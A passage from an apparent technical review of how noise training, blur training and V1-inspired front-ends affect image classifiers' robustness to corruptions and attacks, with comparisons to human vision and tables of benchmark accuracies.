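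ResNeSt-50, a modernised relative of the convolutional network ResNet-50, is a better comparison. It came within about half a point of the transformer on both benchmarks, so a network doesn't need a transformer's structure to reach this level of robustness. The result doesn't show how much of ResNeSt-50's robustness comes from its structural changes and how much from its training.

The training method and data can reduce error even when the structure stays the same. Noisy Student, a method that trains a network on additional images labelled by another network, lowered the error of EfficientNet-B0 by 3.6 points on ImageNet-C, but by only 1.2 on the unfamiliar corruptions. ResNeXt, a convolutional network trained on a very large set of web images, had the lowest error on both benchmarks. The developer with the night camera should therefore train a transformer and a convolutional network on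 the same images, with the same augmentation and training time, before she attributes the result to either structure.

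## Which does more, noise training or architecture, and do the gains add up?

Training improves accuracy on corrupted images far more than a V1 front-end does. Dapello and colleagues compared VOneNet with two ResNet-50s made robust by training. Rusak and colleagues had trained one with adversarial noise and stylised images. The other had adversarial training, which uses attacked images. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last column is the average of the two before it.

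| Network | Clean images | 15 corruptions | Six weak attacks | Corruptions and attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 75.6 | 38.8 | 16.4 | 27.6 |
| VOneNet | 71.7 | 40.0 | 51.1 | 45.6 |
| Adversarial noise and stylised images | 74.1 | 52.6 | 17.3 | 34.9 |
| Adversarial training | 62.4 | 32.3 | 52.3 | 42.3 |

Compared with the ordinary network, VOneNet gained 1.2 points on corruptions and the noise-trained network gained 13.8. Dapello and colleagues still rank VOneNet first because their main score, in the last column, weights attacks and corruptions equally.

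Suppose attacks make up a share $w$ of the score. VOneNet then scores $51.1w+40.0(1-w)$ and the noise-trained network $17.3w+52.6(1-w)$, so VOneNet leads only if $w$ is above about 0.27. If the 15 corruptions and six attacks all counted equally, $w$ would be 0.29 and VOneNet would lead by less than a point. The developer with the night camera expects grain and fog but no attackers, so for her $w$ is zero and the noise-trained network leads by 12.6 points.

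### The lead by category

The next table groups the corruptions by category, with brightness counted as weather. It also includes VOneNet without its internal noise, which is the fairer test of architecture.

| Corruptions | Ordinary ResNet-50 | VOneNet | VOneNet, no internal noise | Adversarial noise and stylised images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 27.3 | 33.3 | 35.5 | 60.7 |
| Blur | 34.3 | 36.2 | 36.1 | 40.9 |
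| Weather | 44.3 | 38.6 | 43.0 | 55.8 |
| Digital | 46.4 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 55.1 |
| All except noise | 41.7 | 41.7 | 43.1 | 50.6 |

The noise-trained network leads in every corruption category. VOneNet beats it on only two of the 15 corruptions, pixelation (63.3% against 58.9%) and JPEG compression (61.0% against 59.3%). Outside the noise category, the complete VOneNet is no better on average than an ordinary ResNet-50, because its losses on weather cancel its gains on blur and digital corruptions.

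The noise-trained network has an advantage in the noise category because its training images contained something close to the test corruption. The last row leaves that category out, and the noise-trained network still leads the better VOneNet by 7.5 points. Part of this lead comes from the stylised images. But Rusak and colleagues gained 4.8 points on the same 12 corruptions by training with Gaussian noise alone, while the V1 filters without internal noise gained 1.4.

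Dapello and colleagues tested the trained network that Rusak and colleagues had published, so the networks being compared had different training schedules. This difference can't explain much of the gap, because the two groups' ordinary ResNet-50s scored within half a point of each other on corrupted images.

Dapello and colleagues also point out that VOneNet needs no extra training, whereas noise training adds passes through the data and the adversarial version also trains a generator. But VOneNet's front-end adds computation for every image. By a rough count, its large filters take about 1.5 billion multiplications per image, compared with 0.1 billion for the layer they replace. Noise training does not change the speed of the finished network.

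VOneNet also lost 3.9 points on clean images, and the noise-trained network lost 1.5. If a camera's damaged pictures resemble ImageNet-C, VOneNet makes fewer errors than an ordinary ResNet-50 only when less than about 24% of all the pictures are clean. The noise-trained network makes fewer errors than the ResNet-50 as long as less than about 90% are clean.

### Eight versions of the V1 front-end

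Changing VOneNet's filters or cell types had helped with some corruptions and hurt with others, so combining several versions might do better than using any one. Baidya, Dapello and colleagues tested this in *Combining Different V1 Brain Model Variants to Improve Robustness to Image Corruptions* (2021), using ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet. They trained eight networks, each with a different V1 front-end, for 60 passes through clean images. One was the standard model, and the others had less internal noise or none, filters from only one band of spatial frequencies, or only one type of cell. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with each category averaged over its individual corruptions.

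| Front-end | Clean | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9 | 21.6 | 17.9 | 25.5 | 27.2 | 23.2 |
| Standard V1 | 52.3 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 24.0 | 26.6 | 24.5 |
| Half the internal noise | 54.4 | 28.1 | 19.6 | 25.8 | 27.9 | 25.1 |
| No internal noise | 56.0 | 24.2 | 18.2 | 26.7 | 27.5 | 24.1 |
| Coarse filters only | 39.0 | 31.3 | 33.5 | 19.0 | 26.6 | 27.3 |
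| Medium filters only | 49.3 | 31.4 | 31.4 | 25.7 | 32.0 | 30.0 |
| Fine filters only | 54.6 | 26.2 | 16.6 | 23.7 | 25.5 | 22.8 |
| Simple cells only | 52.8 | 32.0 | 21.6 | 25.3 | 28.0 | 26.4 |
| Complex cells only | 47.9 | 24.3 | 14.7 | 16.8 | 22.1 | 19.2 |

The choice of filters in a V1 front-end matters more than whether the model has one. Medium filters, from 2 to 5.6 cycles per degree, raised accuracy on corrupted images by 6.9 points but lowered it by 9.6 points on clean images. Fine filters slightly reduced accuracy on corrupted images. Coarse filters did best on blur but lowered accuracy on clean images by almost 20 points.

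Internal noise helped with grain here, by about five points, whereas on full-sized photographs the V1 front-end did slightly better on grain without it.

### Noise training on the same small images

Baidya and colleagues also trained an ordinary ResNet-18 and the standard V1 network with Gaussian noise added to half of the images. They report that noise training raised accuracy on corrupted images by 11% and lowered accuracy on clean images by 6%. These are relative changes, which for the ordinary ResNet-18 amount to a gain of about 2.5 percentage points on corrupted images and a loss of about 3.5 on clean ones.

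Both noise-trained networks improved on noise and blur. This directly tested whether the two methods add up, but Baidya and colleagues published the results only as a chart of relative accuracy, and they give no separate gain in the text for the V1 network with noise training. The experiment therefore shows that the combination worked to some extent, but not how much each part contributed.

A gain of 2.5 points is also suspiciously small, since Rusak and colleagues gained 10 points on ImageNet. The most likely reason is the noise level. Baidya and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.6, which is stronger than the best setting for full-sized photographs, and their images were only 64 pixels wide. (If they added the noise after rescaling pixel values to run from −1 to 1, the equivalent is 0.3, which is still strong for such small images.) They report no search for a better value. They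 also trained on noise from the start, which Rusak and colleagues had found less effective than fine-tuning. The 11% is probably a low estimate of what noise training can do on Tiny ImageNet.

### Eight networks against one

Baidya and colleagues combined the eight V1 networks into an ensemble by showing each picture to all of them and averaging their class scores. Ensembles usually beat single networks even when their members differ only in the random numbers that start their training, so the researchers built two control ensembles of that kind, one of eight ordinary ResNet-18s and one of eight standard V1 networks. The last two rows of the table show single networks that learned from the ensemble.

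| Network | Clean | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 58.9 | 21.6 | 17.9 | 25.5 | 27.2 | 23.2 |
| Eight ResNet-18s | 62.9 | 23.9 | 19.6 | 28.0 | 29.5 | 25.3 |
| Eight standard V1 networks | 56.8 | 33.5 | 22.2 | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 |
| Eight different V1 networks | 59.3 | 34.6 | 27.0 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 31.0 |
| One ResNet-18, distilled | 58.5 | 22.2 | 18.3 | 25.1 | 27.0 | 23.2 |
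| One V1 network without internal noise, distilled | 57.8 | 26.4 | 19.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 | 26.3 |

The ensemble of different V1 networks improved on a single ResNet-18 in every category and was slightly more accurate on clean images. It was clearly worse only on contrast, where accuracy fell from 10.5% to 8.3%. Baidya and colleagues report an overall gain of 38%, which appears to be the average of the relative gains in the four categories, which range from 17% to 60%. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, the gain is 7.8 points, or 34%.

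Baidya and colleagues compare this 38% with the 11% from noise training, but the 38% comes from eight networks and the 11% from one. An ensemble of eight ordinary ResNet-18s already gains 2.2 points over a single one. Compared with that ensemble, the V1 ensemble scores 5.6 points higher on corrupted images and 3.6 points lower on clean ones. The proper comparison would have been with an ensemble of eight noise-trained networks, which they did not train.

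Variety among the front-ends matters, since an ensemble of eight different V1 networks beat eight copies of the standard one by three points. But the single network with medium filters reached 30.0%, only one point below the whole ensemble. The other seven mainly improved accuracy on clean images, which rose from 49.3% to 59.3%.

Running one noisy network several times does not replace using different networks. Piper and colleagues averaged the outputs of EVNet, which has retina and V1 stages, over repeated passes of the same image, and accuracy rose only marginally.

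### Distilling the ensemble

An ensemble of eight networks takes about eight times as much computing per picture as a single network, which may be too much for a camera. Distillation trains a single student network to reproduce the class probabilities of a larger teacher. A teacher might assign a picture a 70% probability of "wolf" and 25% of "husky", which provides more information than the label alone.

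Baidya and colleagues distilled the ensemble into three students. Accuracy on corrupted images did not improve for the ordinary ResNet-18 and rose by less than half a point for the standard V1 network. For the V1 network without internal noise, it rose from 24.1% to 26.3%, and clean accuracy rose from 56.0% to 57.8%. This student's accuracy on corrupted images was 3.1 points higher than an ordinary ResNet-18's, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 13%.

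The combined gain from architecture and training was larger here than the sum of their separate gains. Distillation alone added nothing and the front-end alone added one point, but together they added three. The models in the teacher ensemble all had V1 front-ends, so their outputs were probably easier for a student with similar filters to reproduce. Internal noise may have made this harder by disturbing the signals the student was learning from.

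In the same study, the distilled network did slightly better than the noise-trained network, lost less clean accuracy, and never trained on a corrupted image. However, producing it required training nine networks, and the noise-trained network used a poorly chosen noise level.

### Front-ends trained with PRIME

In 2020 Dapello and colleagues suggested that VOneNet's gains "could be stacked" with those of training methods. Piper and colleagues tested this on full-sized photographs in 2025 by combining VOneNet and EVNet with the augmentation method PRIME. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Renditions are drawings, cartoons and similar pictures, and the attack column gives the average accuracy over 12 attacks, including strong ones.

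| Network | Clean | 15 corruptions | Renditions | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.4 | 38.8 | 33.3 | 8.3 |
| VOneNet | 72.9 | 40.4 | 37.1 | 26.1 |
| EVNet | 70.4 | 41.9 | 38.1 | 28.3 |
| ResNet-50 with PRIME | 76.0 | 52.6 | 42.8 | 14.3 |
| VOneNet with PRIME | 74.0 | 53.4 | 44.3 | 28.7 |
| EVNet with PRIME | 72.0 | 53.2 | 44.2 | 30.7 |

To check whether two gains add up, write $A$ for accuracy and calculate

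$$
I=A_{\text{both}}-A_{\text{training}}-A_{\text{architecture}}+A_{\text{neither}} .
$$

$I$ is zero if the gains add exactly, negative if they overlap, and positive if the combined gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains. For distillation and the V1 front-end without internal noise, $I$ was about +2 points.

On corruptions, PRIME alone gained 13.8 points and EVNet alone gained 3.1. EVNet added only 0.6 points on top of PRIME, four-fifths less than it gained alone, so $I$ for the pair is 53.2 − 52.6 − 41.9 + 38.8, or −2.5. VOneNet gained 1.6 points alone and 0.8 on top of PRIME. On renditions, the front-ends also added only about 1.5 points to PRIME.

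By contrast, EVNet raised accuracy under adversarial attack by 20.0 points alone and by 16.4 points when added to PRIME, so most of the gain remained.

Piper and colleagues describe the benefits as additive because EVNet raised PRIME's combined robustness score, the average of the last three columns, by 6.2 points. Almost nine-tenths of that rise comes from better robustness to attacks, so "additive" does not accurately describe the result for corruptions alone.

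The three PRIME networks each had 50 more passes of training than the others. The comparison between their front-ends is still fair, but some of the gain from PRIME may come from the longer training. Clean accuracy rose in all three networks, which would fit this explanation.

The front-ends still lowered clean accuracy when combined with PRIME. EVNet with PRIME was 4.0 points less accurate than ResNet-50 with PRIME on clean pictures and 0.6 points more accurate on corrupted ones. It would make fewer errors overall only if less than about 13% of the pictures were clean. For VOneNet, the limit is about 29%.

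### When the gains add

The gains from EVNet and PRIME probably overlap because both methods help with noise. About two-thirds of EVNet's gain on corruptions came from the three noise corruptions, and PRIME's colour changes already make training images look noisy. Once the later layers have learned to cope with noisy images, a front-end that filters out some of the noise adds less. Piper and colleagues give no results by category for the PRIME networks, so this explanation is unconfirmed. They also kept the internal noise in both front-ends, which probably hurts on fog, so a version without it might add more.

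*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, a 2025 paper, applies similar reasoning to pairs of augmentations. It predicts how well two will combine from how densely each fills the space close to the original images. AugMix covers this space well, while DeepAugment and stylised images leave it sparse. The paper therefore predicts that AugMix will combine well with either of them, but that DeepAugment and stylised images will add little to each other. Its tests found notable gains from both pairs that included AugMix.

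Mintun and colleagues' ImageNet-C results fit the prediction for AugMix. AugMix reduced ResNet-50's error by 8.9 points when used alone and by 5.6 points when added to DeepAugment, so it kept 63% of its gain. EVNet kept 19% of its gain when added to PRIME.

The gains from noise training and stylised images overlap even less outside the noise category. Rusak and colleagues found that training on adversarial noise with 3x3 filters gained 4.7 points on the other 12 corruptions, stylised images gained 4.3, and the two together gained 8.3. A developer who has already trained on noise would therefore do better to add an augmentation unlike noise than a V1 front-end.

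Training can also add noise inside a network, without fixed filters. NoisyMix adds noise to a network's internal signals while blending pairs of training examples, and combines this with AugMix and a consistency term. According to *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), it ranks first for corruption robustness on CIFAR images in RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes data augmentation as a dominant research direction and lists biologically inspired architectures among the alternatives.

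### What a fair comparison needs

The developer could settle the question for her own camera with four networks: ResNet-50 with and without a front-end, each trained with and without noise. The experiments above suggest some conditions for the test:

- All four networks should have the same total number of training passes, including any fine-tuning.
- The front-end should have no internal noise, since that is a form of noise training too.
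- She should search for the best noise level separately for each architecture. A front-end changes how much of the noise reaches the later layers, so the same σ may not suit both.
- She should compare one network with one network, or eight with eight, and measure the computing time per picture.
- Clean pictures, grain and fog need separate scores.
- She should train each network several times. VOneNet's accuracy on single noise corruptions varied by more than a point between runs, which is more than either front-end added to PRIME.

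## Does noise training make networks more like human vision?

Researchers who build V1 front-ends copy the structure of the visual system in the hope of copying its robustness. But people may owe much of that robustness to experience, since they see objects in rain, in poor light and out of the corner of the eye. If so, noise training also imitates biology, because it gives a network some of the same experience. A V1 front-end is the closer imitation if the robustness instead evolved as part of the visual system.

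Geirhos and colleagues found that noise-trained networks can outperform people on the type of noise used in training, but high accuracy alone doesn't make a network humanlike. In *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021) tested whether the same pictures are hard for these networks and for people, and whether the networks process the pictures in a similar way to the brain.

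### Grain and clouds

They hid greyscale photographs in two kinds of noise. One was Gaussian noise, drawn separately for each pixel. The other, Fourier phase-scrambled noise, had the same average strength at each spatial frequency as the photographs, but with the wave patterns shifted at random. Neighbouring pixels in this noise vary together, so it looks like clouds and not like grain. Each test image $T$ was a blend of a photograph $S$ and noise $N$:

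$$
T=wS+(1-w)N .
$$

The signal share $w$ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clear photograph. Twenty people saw 800 photographs for 200 milliseconds each and chose among 16 categories. Eight networks trained on clear photographs, including AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, did the same task. The table gives the signal share at which accuracy reached 50%, so a lower value means greater robustness.

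| | Gaussian noise | Cloudy noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.255 | 0.315 |
| Standard networks | 0.535 | 0.446 |

The Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 1/6 before blending. Blending also reduces the photograph's contrast to a fraction $w$, so the equivalent noise level on a full-contrast picture, ignoring clipping, is

$$
\sigma_{\text{equivalent}}=\frac{1-w}{6w} .
$$

People's threshold corresponds to a σ of about 0.49, above the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C (0.38). The networks' threshold corresponds to a σ of only 0.14.

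People coped better with grainy noise than with cloud-like noise, while seven of the eight networks showed the reverse. The networks' result surprised the researchers, because averaging neighbouring pixels removes much of the grainy noise but little of the cloud-like noise, and the networks evidently did not do this. Jang and colleagues did not match the strength of the two noises, so the difference between them means little within either group. The reversal between people and networks is more reliable.

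### Matching people picture by picture

Jang and colleagues then fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained VGG-19 for 20 passes through 20,800 photographs from the 16 categories. Training at a single noise level improved accuracy on noisy pictures but reduced it on clean ones. Mixing in clean pictures solved this, as it did for Rusak and colleagues. The best results came from a signal share of 0.2, equivalent to a σ of about 0.67. At 0.1 the task became too hard and the network learned less.

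The final network trained on clean pictures and on pictures with both kinds of noise, grain and clouds, at signal shares from 0.2 to 0.99. It had lower thresholds than all 20 people on both kinds of noise and, like people, did better on grain than on clouds.

A second experiment tested whether the pictures that were hard for people were also hard for the network. Another 20 people watched each photograph emerge slowly from Gaussian noise and pressed a key when they could name the object. They earned more for correct answers at lower signal shares, and 90.3% of their answers were correct. For each picture, the researchers compared the signal share people needed with the share at which the network reached 90% accuracy.

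Human and network thresholds had a correlation of 0.53 for the noise-trained VGG-19, compared with 0.24 for a VGG-19 given the same amount of extra training on clean pictures only. Squaring these values shows that the noise-trained network accounted for about 28% of the variation in human thresholds, and the clean-trained one for about 6%. But when Jang and colleagues split the people into two random halves, the halves' average thresholds had a correlation of 0.94. Noise training therefore makes a network considerably more humanlike, but most of what people have in common remains unexplained.

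After each answer, people also painted over the parts of the picture that had helped them. The researchers compared these areas with maps of the pixels that contributed most to each network's decision. Both networks' maps resembled the human ones for nearly clear pictures, but only the noise-trained network's maps did so in heavy noise.

### Brain responses and network layers

To compare the networks with the brain, Jang and colleagues scanned people in a 7-tesla magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) machine and obtained usable data from eight of them. Each person saw 16 pictures in three versions: clean, with Gaussian noise, and with cloudy noise. The researchers measured how similar the brain's responses were for every pair of the 48 images. They did the same for each network layer and correlated the two sets of similarities.

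In the first three layers, the networks matched the brain about equally well. From the fourth layer on, the noise-trained network matched it better, both in early visual areas, including V1, and in later areas that respond to whole objects. Training alone can therefore make a network resemble V1 more closely, which is another reason not to read the correlation Dapello and colleagues found as evidence for built-in structure.

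The researchers also measured how strongly noise disturbed each layer of VGG-19. They correlated each layer's responses to a noisy picture with its responses to the clean version, and found the signal share at which the correlation reached 0.5. The table shows the average change in this threshold from one layer to the next, going from the start of the network to the end.

| Network | Gaussian noise | Cloudy noise |
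|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.008 | +0.012 |
| Noise-trained | −0.017 | −0.002 |

The disturbance grew from layer to layer in the standard network, whereas successive layers of the noise-trained network removed Gaussian noise, probably by combining signals from larger and larger areas. Combining signals works much less well for cloudy noise, because neighbouring pixels share the same error, and the threshold for this noise hardly changed.

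Noise training left the filters of the first layer almost unchanged and altered those of layers 2 to 17. A V1 front-end instead replaces the first filters and leaves the later layers to adapt. The two methods can still provide some of the same protection, which would explain why the gains from front-ends and from PRIME overlapped so much on corrupted images.

### Transfer to other degradations

Training on only one of the two noises improved accuracy specifically on that noise. But networks trained on Gaussian noise also did well on salt-and-pepper noise, which Jang and colleagues generated using Geirhos and colleagues' method. Geirhos and colleagues had found almost no transfer between uniform and salt-and-pepper noise. Jang and colleagues used Gaussian noise instead of uniform noise, and they fine-tuned a network already trained on clear photographs. Either difference may help explain the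 better transfer.

Training on cloudy noise helped with high-pass filtered pictures, which keep only fine detail, but reduced accuracy on low-pass filtered ones. Training on both kinds of noise kept the gain without reducing accuracy on low-pass filtered pictures. In a test with 102 photographs from the web, a version of VGG-19 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes with both kinds of noise also recognised vehicles in bad weather better than the standard network. Its advantage was significant only when people had rated the weather's effect on the picture as moderate or strong.

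Jang and colleagues suggest that people acquire at least part of their robustness through experience. In a commentary on the study, *Noise increases the correspondence between artificial and human vision*, Thompson (2021) accepts that noise training makes the network's internal processing more like the brain's, but considers the mechanism an open question. The vehicle test suggests that exposure to degraded images helps with any new images that have similar statistics. But people generalise between distortions that look alike to them, and the networks of Geirhos and colleagues did not. Thompson therefore thinks that human vision probably has inductive biases that current networks and training methods lack.

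Thompson also points out that two kinds of noise are too few to settle how well training generalises, and that several researchers doubt the methods for mapping which pixels affect a network's output. The similar results for people and networks show that noise training can produce some humanlike behaviour, but not that people became robust in the same way.

### What people learn from practice

If people's robustness comes from experience, adults should be able to improve with practice. Jang and Tong (2025), in *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, trained 20 adults on 800 noisy pictures, none repeated, over four sessions of about an hour each. Afterwards, the adults could recognise objects they had never seen before in pictures with a lower share of signal, so they had learned more than the training pictures.

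The researchers also trained six convolutional networks on noisy versions of the same 800 pictures. The networks had already learned from clear photographs but were much less robust than people. After this training, their thresholds were similar to those of the trained adults. A network that can already recognise clear pictures may therefore need few noisy ones, although each network passed through the set 100 times.

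A second experiment tested what the adults had learned. One group of 16 practised on 400 noisy pictures of animals, and another 16 practised on 400 pictures of objects such as teapots and sports cars. If practice had taught them to filter out noise, both groups should have improved on everything. Instead, all 16 people in the animal group improved on animals, but the group did not improve on objects. In the object group, 13 of 16 improved on objects, with no significant gain on animals. (The difference between practised and unpractised categories was clear for the animal group but only marginally significant for the object group.)

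Unlike people, networks that had trained only on clear photographs also improved on categories they had not practiced in noise. After training on noisy animals, they improved greatly on animals and moderately on objects, and the reverse held for networks trained on noisy objects. Jang and Tong reasoned that people might already have learned the part of the skill that applies across categories from everyday noise such as rain and snow. They first trained the networks on all 16 categories in moderate noise, with signal shares from 0.6 to 1, until the networks roughly matched people's accuracy before practice. Further training on either animals or objects in heavy noise then helped only with the trained categories, as it had with people.

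Experiments on VGG-19 suggested where the two kinds of learning occur. When the researchers allowed only the first four layers to change, training on either group of categories improved accuracy on both. When they allowed only layers 13 to 19 to change, accuracy improved mostly on the trained categories. Adults who practise may therefore mainly adjust later stages of the visual system, because the earlier stages already handle noise well.

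The experiment is good evidence that people can become more robust through learning, but weaker evidence that they acquired their original robustness that way. Moderate noise training gave the networks a starting point like people's, but a built-in mechanism might have done the same. Jang and Tong did not test a network with a V1 front-end instead of early noise training. If such a network also improved only on the practised categories, the human pattern would fit either explanation.

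The noise-trained networks did much better on impulse, shot and speckle noise, and also improved on pixelation and JPEG compression. They improved slightly on blur, but did not improve on most of the other ImageNet-C corruptions.

### Training on blur

People rarely see pixel noise, but everyone sees blur, because the eye resolves fine detail only near the centre of gaze and objects nearer or farther than the point of focus are blurred. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, therefore trained eight convolutional networks from scratch on blurred and clear ImageNet photographs.

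One version of the training imitated the blur people experience in everyday tasks such as making a sandwich. The researchers estimated this blur from recordings of eye movements and distances. This version left 69.4% of the images clear and blurred most of the rest only slightly. The other version, strong blur, approximated the loss of detail towards the edge of vision. It used clear images and images with a Gaussian blur of standard deviation 1, 2, 4 or 8 pixels, all equally often.

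The blur-trained networks were significantly more accurate on 14 of ImageNet-C's 19 corruptions (the main 15 and the four extra ones). Training on strong blur helped with every kind of blur and noise, and with elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression, but not with weather, brightness, contrast, saturation or spatter. These results resemble the effect of Yin and colleagues' low-pass filter, and the networks had come to respond most strongly to coarser patterns. The developer with the night camera could add strong blur to her training images to help with grain and poor focus, but she shouldn't expect it to help in fog.

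Blur training carried over to noise in Jang and Tong's experiments, but not in those of Dodge and Karam or of Gao and colleagues. Jang and Tong included blurred images from the start and trained for 70 passes, whereas the other two groups fine-tuned networks that had already learned from clear photographs. Longer exposure to blur may have led Jang and Tong's networks to build their features around coarser patterns. The experiments also differ in other ways, so the timing of the blur is only a possible explanation.

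The strong-blur networks also matched human brain responses better than standard networks did, including responses to noisy pictures. They better predicted the responses of neurons in macaque areas V1 and V2, but not in later areas. On pictures with conflicting shape and texture, they favoured shape more than 60% of the time, which is still less often than humans do.

The network's structure mattered less than these gains might suggest. CORnet-S, which passes signals repeatedly through the same layers, as the brain does, gained no more from blur training than a deeper network without such loops. Three vision transformers also became more robust, although their structure is very different from that of the visual system.

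*Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* reports less favourable results. It also reports that training on a mixture of sharp and blurred images brings networks' tolerance of blur closest to that of people. But the networks improved little, if at all, at recognising global shape, and they did not combine coarse and fine detail as the human visual cortex does. The strength of the blur may explain part of the disagreement, because Jang and Tong found only a small shift towards relying on shape when the blur was weak.

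### Noise, blur and weather compared

In the conference abstract *Better Models Through Worse Images*, Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026) trained AlexNet and VGG-19 on clear images, blur, Gaussian noise, uniform noise, or a mixture of snow, fog and rain. They measured how much blur or noise each network could tolerate and compared the results with the thresholds of 20 people for each kind of degradation.

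Blur training gave the broadest gains, improving tolerance of both blur and noise. Noise training helped greatly with noise and modestly with blur, and weather training was clearly the weakest. But noise-trained networks correlated most strongly with human thresholds, so the training that transfers most widely may not make a network the most humanlike.

Parde and colleagues attribute the weak effect of weather training to the mildness of the weather, because networks trained on milder noise did about as badly. The abstract gives no accuracy figures and no results on weather images, where weather training was most likely to help. Even so, the finding is some evidence against the idea that people become robust to noise by encountering rain and snow. Ordinary weather may be too mild or too rare to have much effect, which makes blur a more plausible source of useful experience.

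### Copying the development of vision

A baby's vision is blurry and takes years to mature. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images that changed as human vision does from birth to age 25. Early images were blurred and almost colourless, and their lower-contrast spatial frequencies were removed to imitate a baby's low sensitivity to contrast. The images gradually became normal during training.

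At the highest severities, a ResNet-50 trained this way was about twice as accurate as an ordinary one on noise, blur and weather such as rain and snow, though the ordinary network's accuracy was low. Contrast sensitivity contributed most. Training with only the changes in sharpness helped with some blurs and with JPEG compression, but did little against noise and weather.

This seems to conflict with the success of strong blur against noise, but the training schedules differed. Jang and Tong kept blurred images throughout training, having found earlier that a network trained on progressively clearer images soon loses its ability to recognise blurry ones. In the developmental schedule, blur also fades during training, but contrast sensitivity matures more slowly, so it affects the images for longer.

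Lu and colleagues also found that a network relied less on shape when it saw the same stages in a random order than when it saw them in developmental order. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026) also report that infant-like training made networks that learned without labels more robust to corruptions.

### How early do people become robust?

If people became robust by slowly accumulating experience, young children should be much less robust than adults. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann tested this prediction in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2023) with 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. Some participants saw pictures with salt-and-pepper noise on up to 35% of the pixels. Others saw pictures with scrambled local shapes, or pictures with conflicting shape and texture.

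Children aged four to six were less accurate than adults even on undistorted pictures, mainly because they did badly on a few categories such as clocks and knives. But noise reduced both groups' accuracy by about the same proportion, and the other distortion had nearly the same proportional effect on both. The children were also more robust than networks trained on ImageNet, and they relied on shape almost as strongly as adults did.

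Huber and colleagues estimated that people have seen at most about 779 million images by the ages of 13 to 15, counting no more than one image for each pause of the eyes. A network with similar accuracy on distorted images had processed about 7.2 billion images in training. They conclude that human robustness is unlikely to come merely from accumulating experience with distorted images.

The results are stronger evidence against slow learning through childhood than against learning in the first few years. A five-year-old has had around 200 million views of the world, many of which included blur, assuming about 12 waking hours a day and 2.56 eye pauses a second, the rate Huber and colleagues use for the youngest group. The networks that reached human thresholds after training on 800 noisy pictures also show that robustness can develop quickly once a system recognises clear objects.

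The age at which children reach adult levels depends partly on the measure. *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* cites earlier research in which children did not recognise objects in clutter, noise and other difficult conditions as well as adults until at least the age of ten. Huber and colleagues also found that total accuracy rose with age, especially between the youngest group and the seven- to nine-year-olds, but the proportion of accuracy lost to distortion changed little. Their comparison with adults is imprecise because only three adults took part in each experiment.

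### Learned, built in or both

The evidence supports a role for learning, since adults improve within hours and both noise and blur training make networks more humanlike, but it doesn't show that learning is the main source of human robustness. People cope with unfamiliar distortions better than networks trained on one kind of noise, and children do so after far less visual input than the most robust networks need. A suitable built-in structure could explain both facts, although none of the V1 front-ends described so far provides anything close to human robustness.

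The two explanations also overlap. Peripheral vision has low resolution because of the eye's anatomy, but this also means the brain constantly receives degraded images to learn from. Jang and Tong tried a simple version of this by training AlexNet on a mixture of clear images and images that became blurrier towards the edges. The network became more robust, even on test images without the added blur. In this case, a feature of the visual system's structure helped because of the training images it produced, and a developer can supply such images without changing the network.

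## Do the gains reach attacks, real photographs and large pre-trained models?

Most of the experiments so far used software to corrupt ImageNet or CIFAR-10 photographs, and the networks had usually trained only on those collections. Outside these conditions, noise training helps less. It gives some protection against weak attacks, but far less than training on attacks does. Its benefit for naturally unusual pictures is uncertain. Large models trained on web images already do well on ImageNet-C, perhaps because their training images include similar corruptions.

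### Noise-trained networks under attack

Rusak and colleagues attacked their ResNet-50s in two ways. One attack limited the total size of the change to about 0.12, measured the same way as the size of a noise pattern. The other changed each pixel value by at most 0.001, about a quarter of the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Both changes are tiny next to the Gaussian noise of size 39 that the ordinary network typically tolerates. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

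| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean images | Attack with limited total size | Attack with limited change per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 75.2 | 41.1 | 18.1 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.3 | 49.0 | 28.1 |
| Adversarial noise, 1x1 | 75.7 | 50.1 | 28.6 |
| Adversarial training | 60.5 | 58.1 | 58.5 |

Gaussian noise training raised accuracy by 8 points under the first attack and 10 under the second, but the network remained very vulnerable. The second attack lowered its accuracy by 47 points, compared with only 2 for the adversarially trained network, but adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy by about 15 points. Training on adversarial noise gave almost no more protection than training on Gaussian noise, probably because the generator's noise is still random and isn't tailored to a particular picture.

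Dapello and colleagues compared a noise-trained network with VOneNet and found that noise training gave almost no protection against attacks. But some of their attacks could change each pixel about four times as much as the attack in the table. Small gains in robustness disappear quickly as attacks get stronger, which may explain much of the difference between the two groups' results.

### From errors in noise to attacks

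Ford and colleagues argue that errors in random noise and errors under attack have the same geometric cause. Suppose a flat boundary separates the images a classifier labels correctly from those it gets wrong. If the classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, the distance from the clean image to the boundary is

$$
d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),
$$

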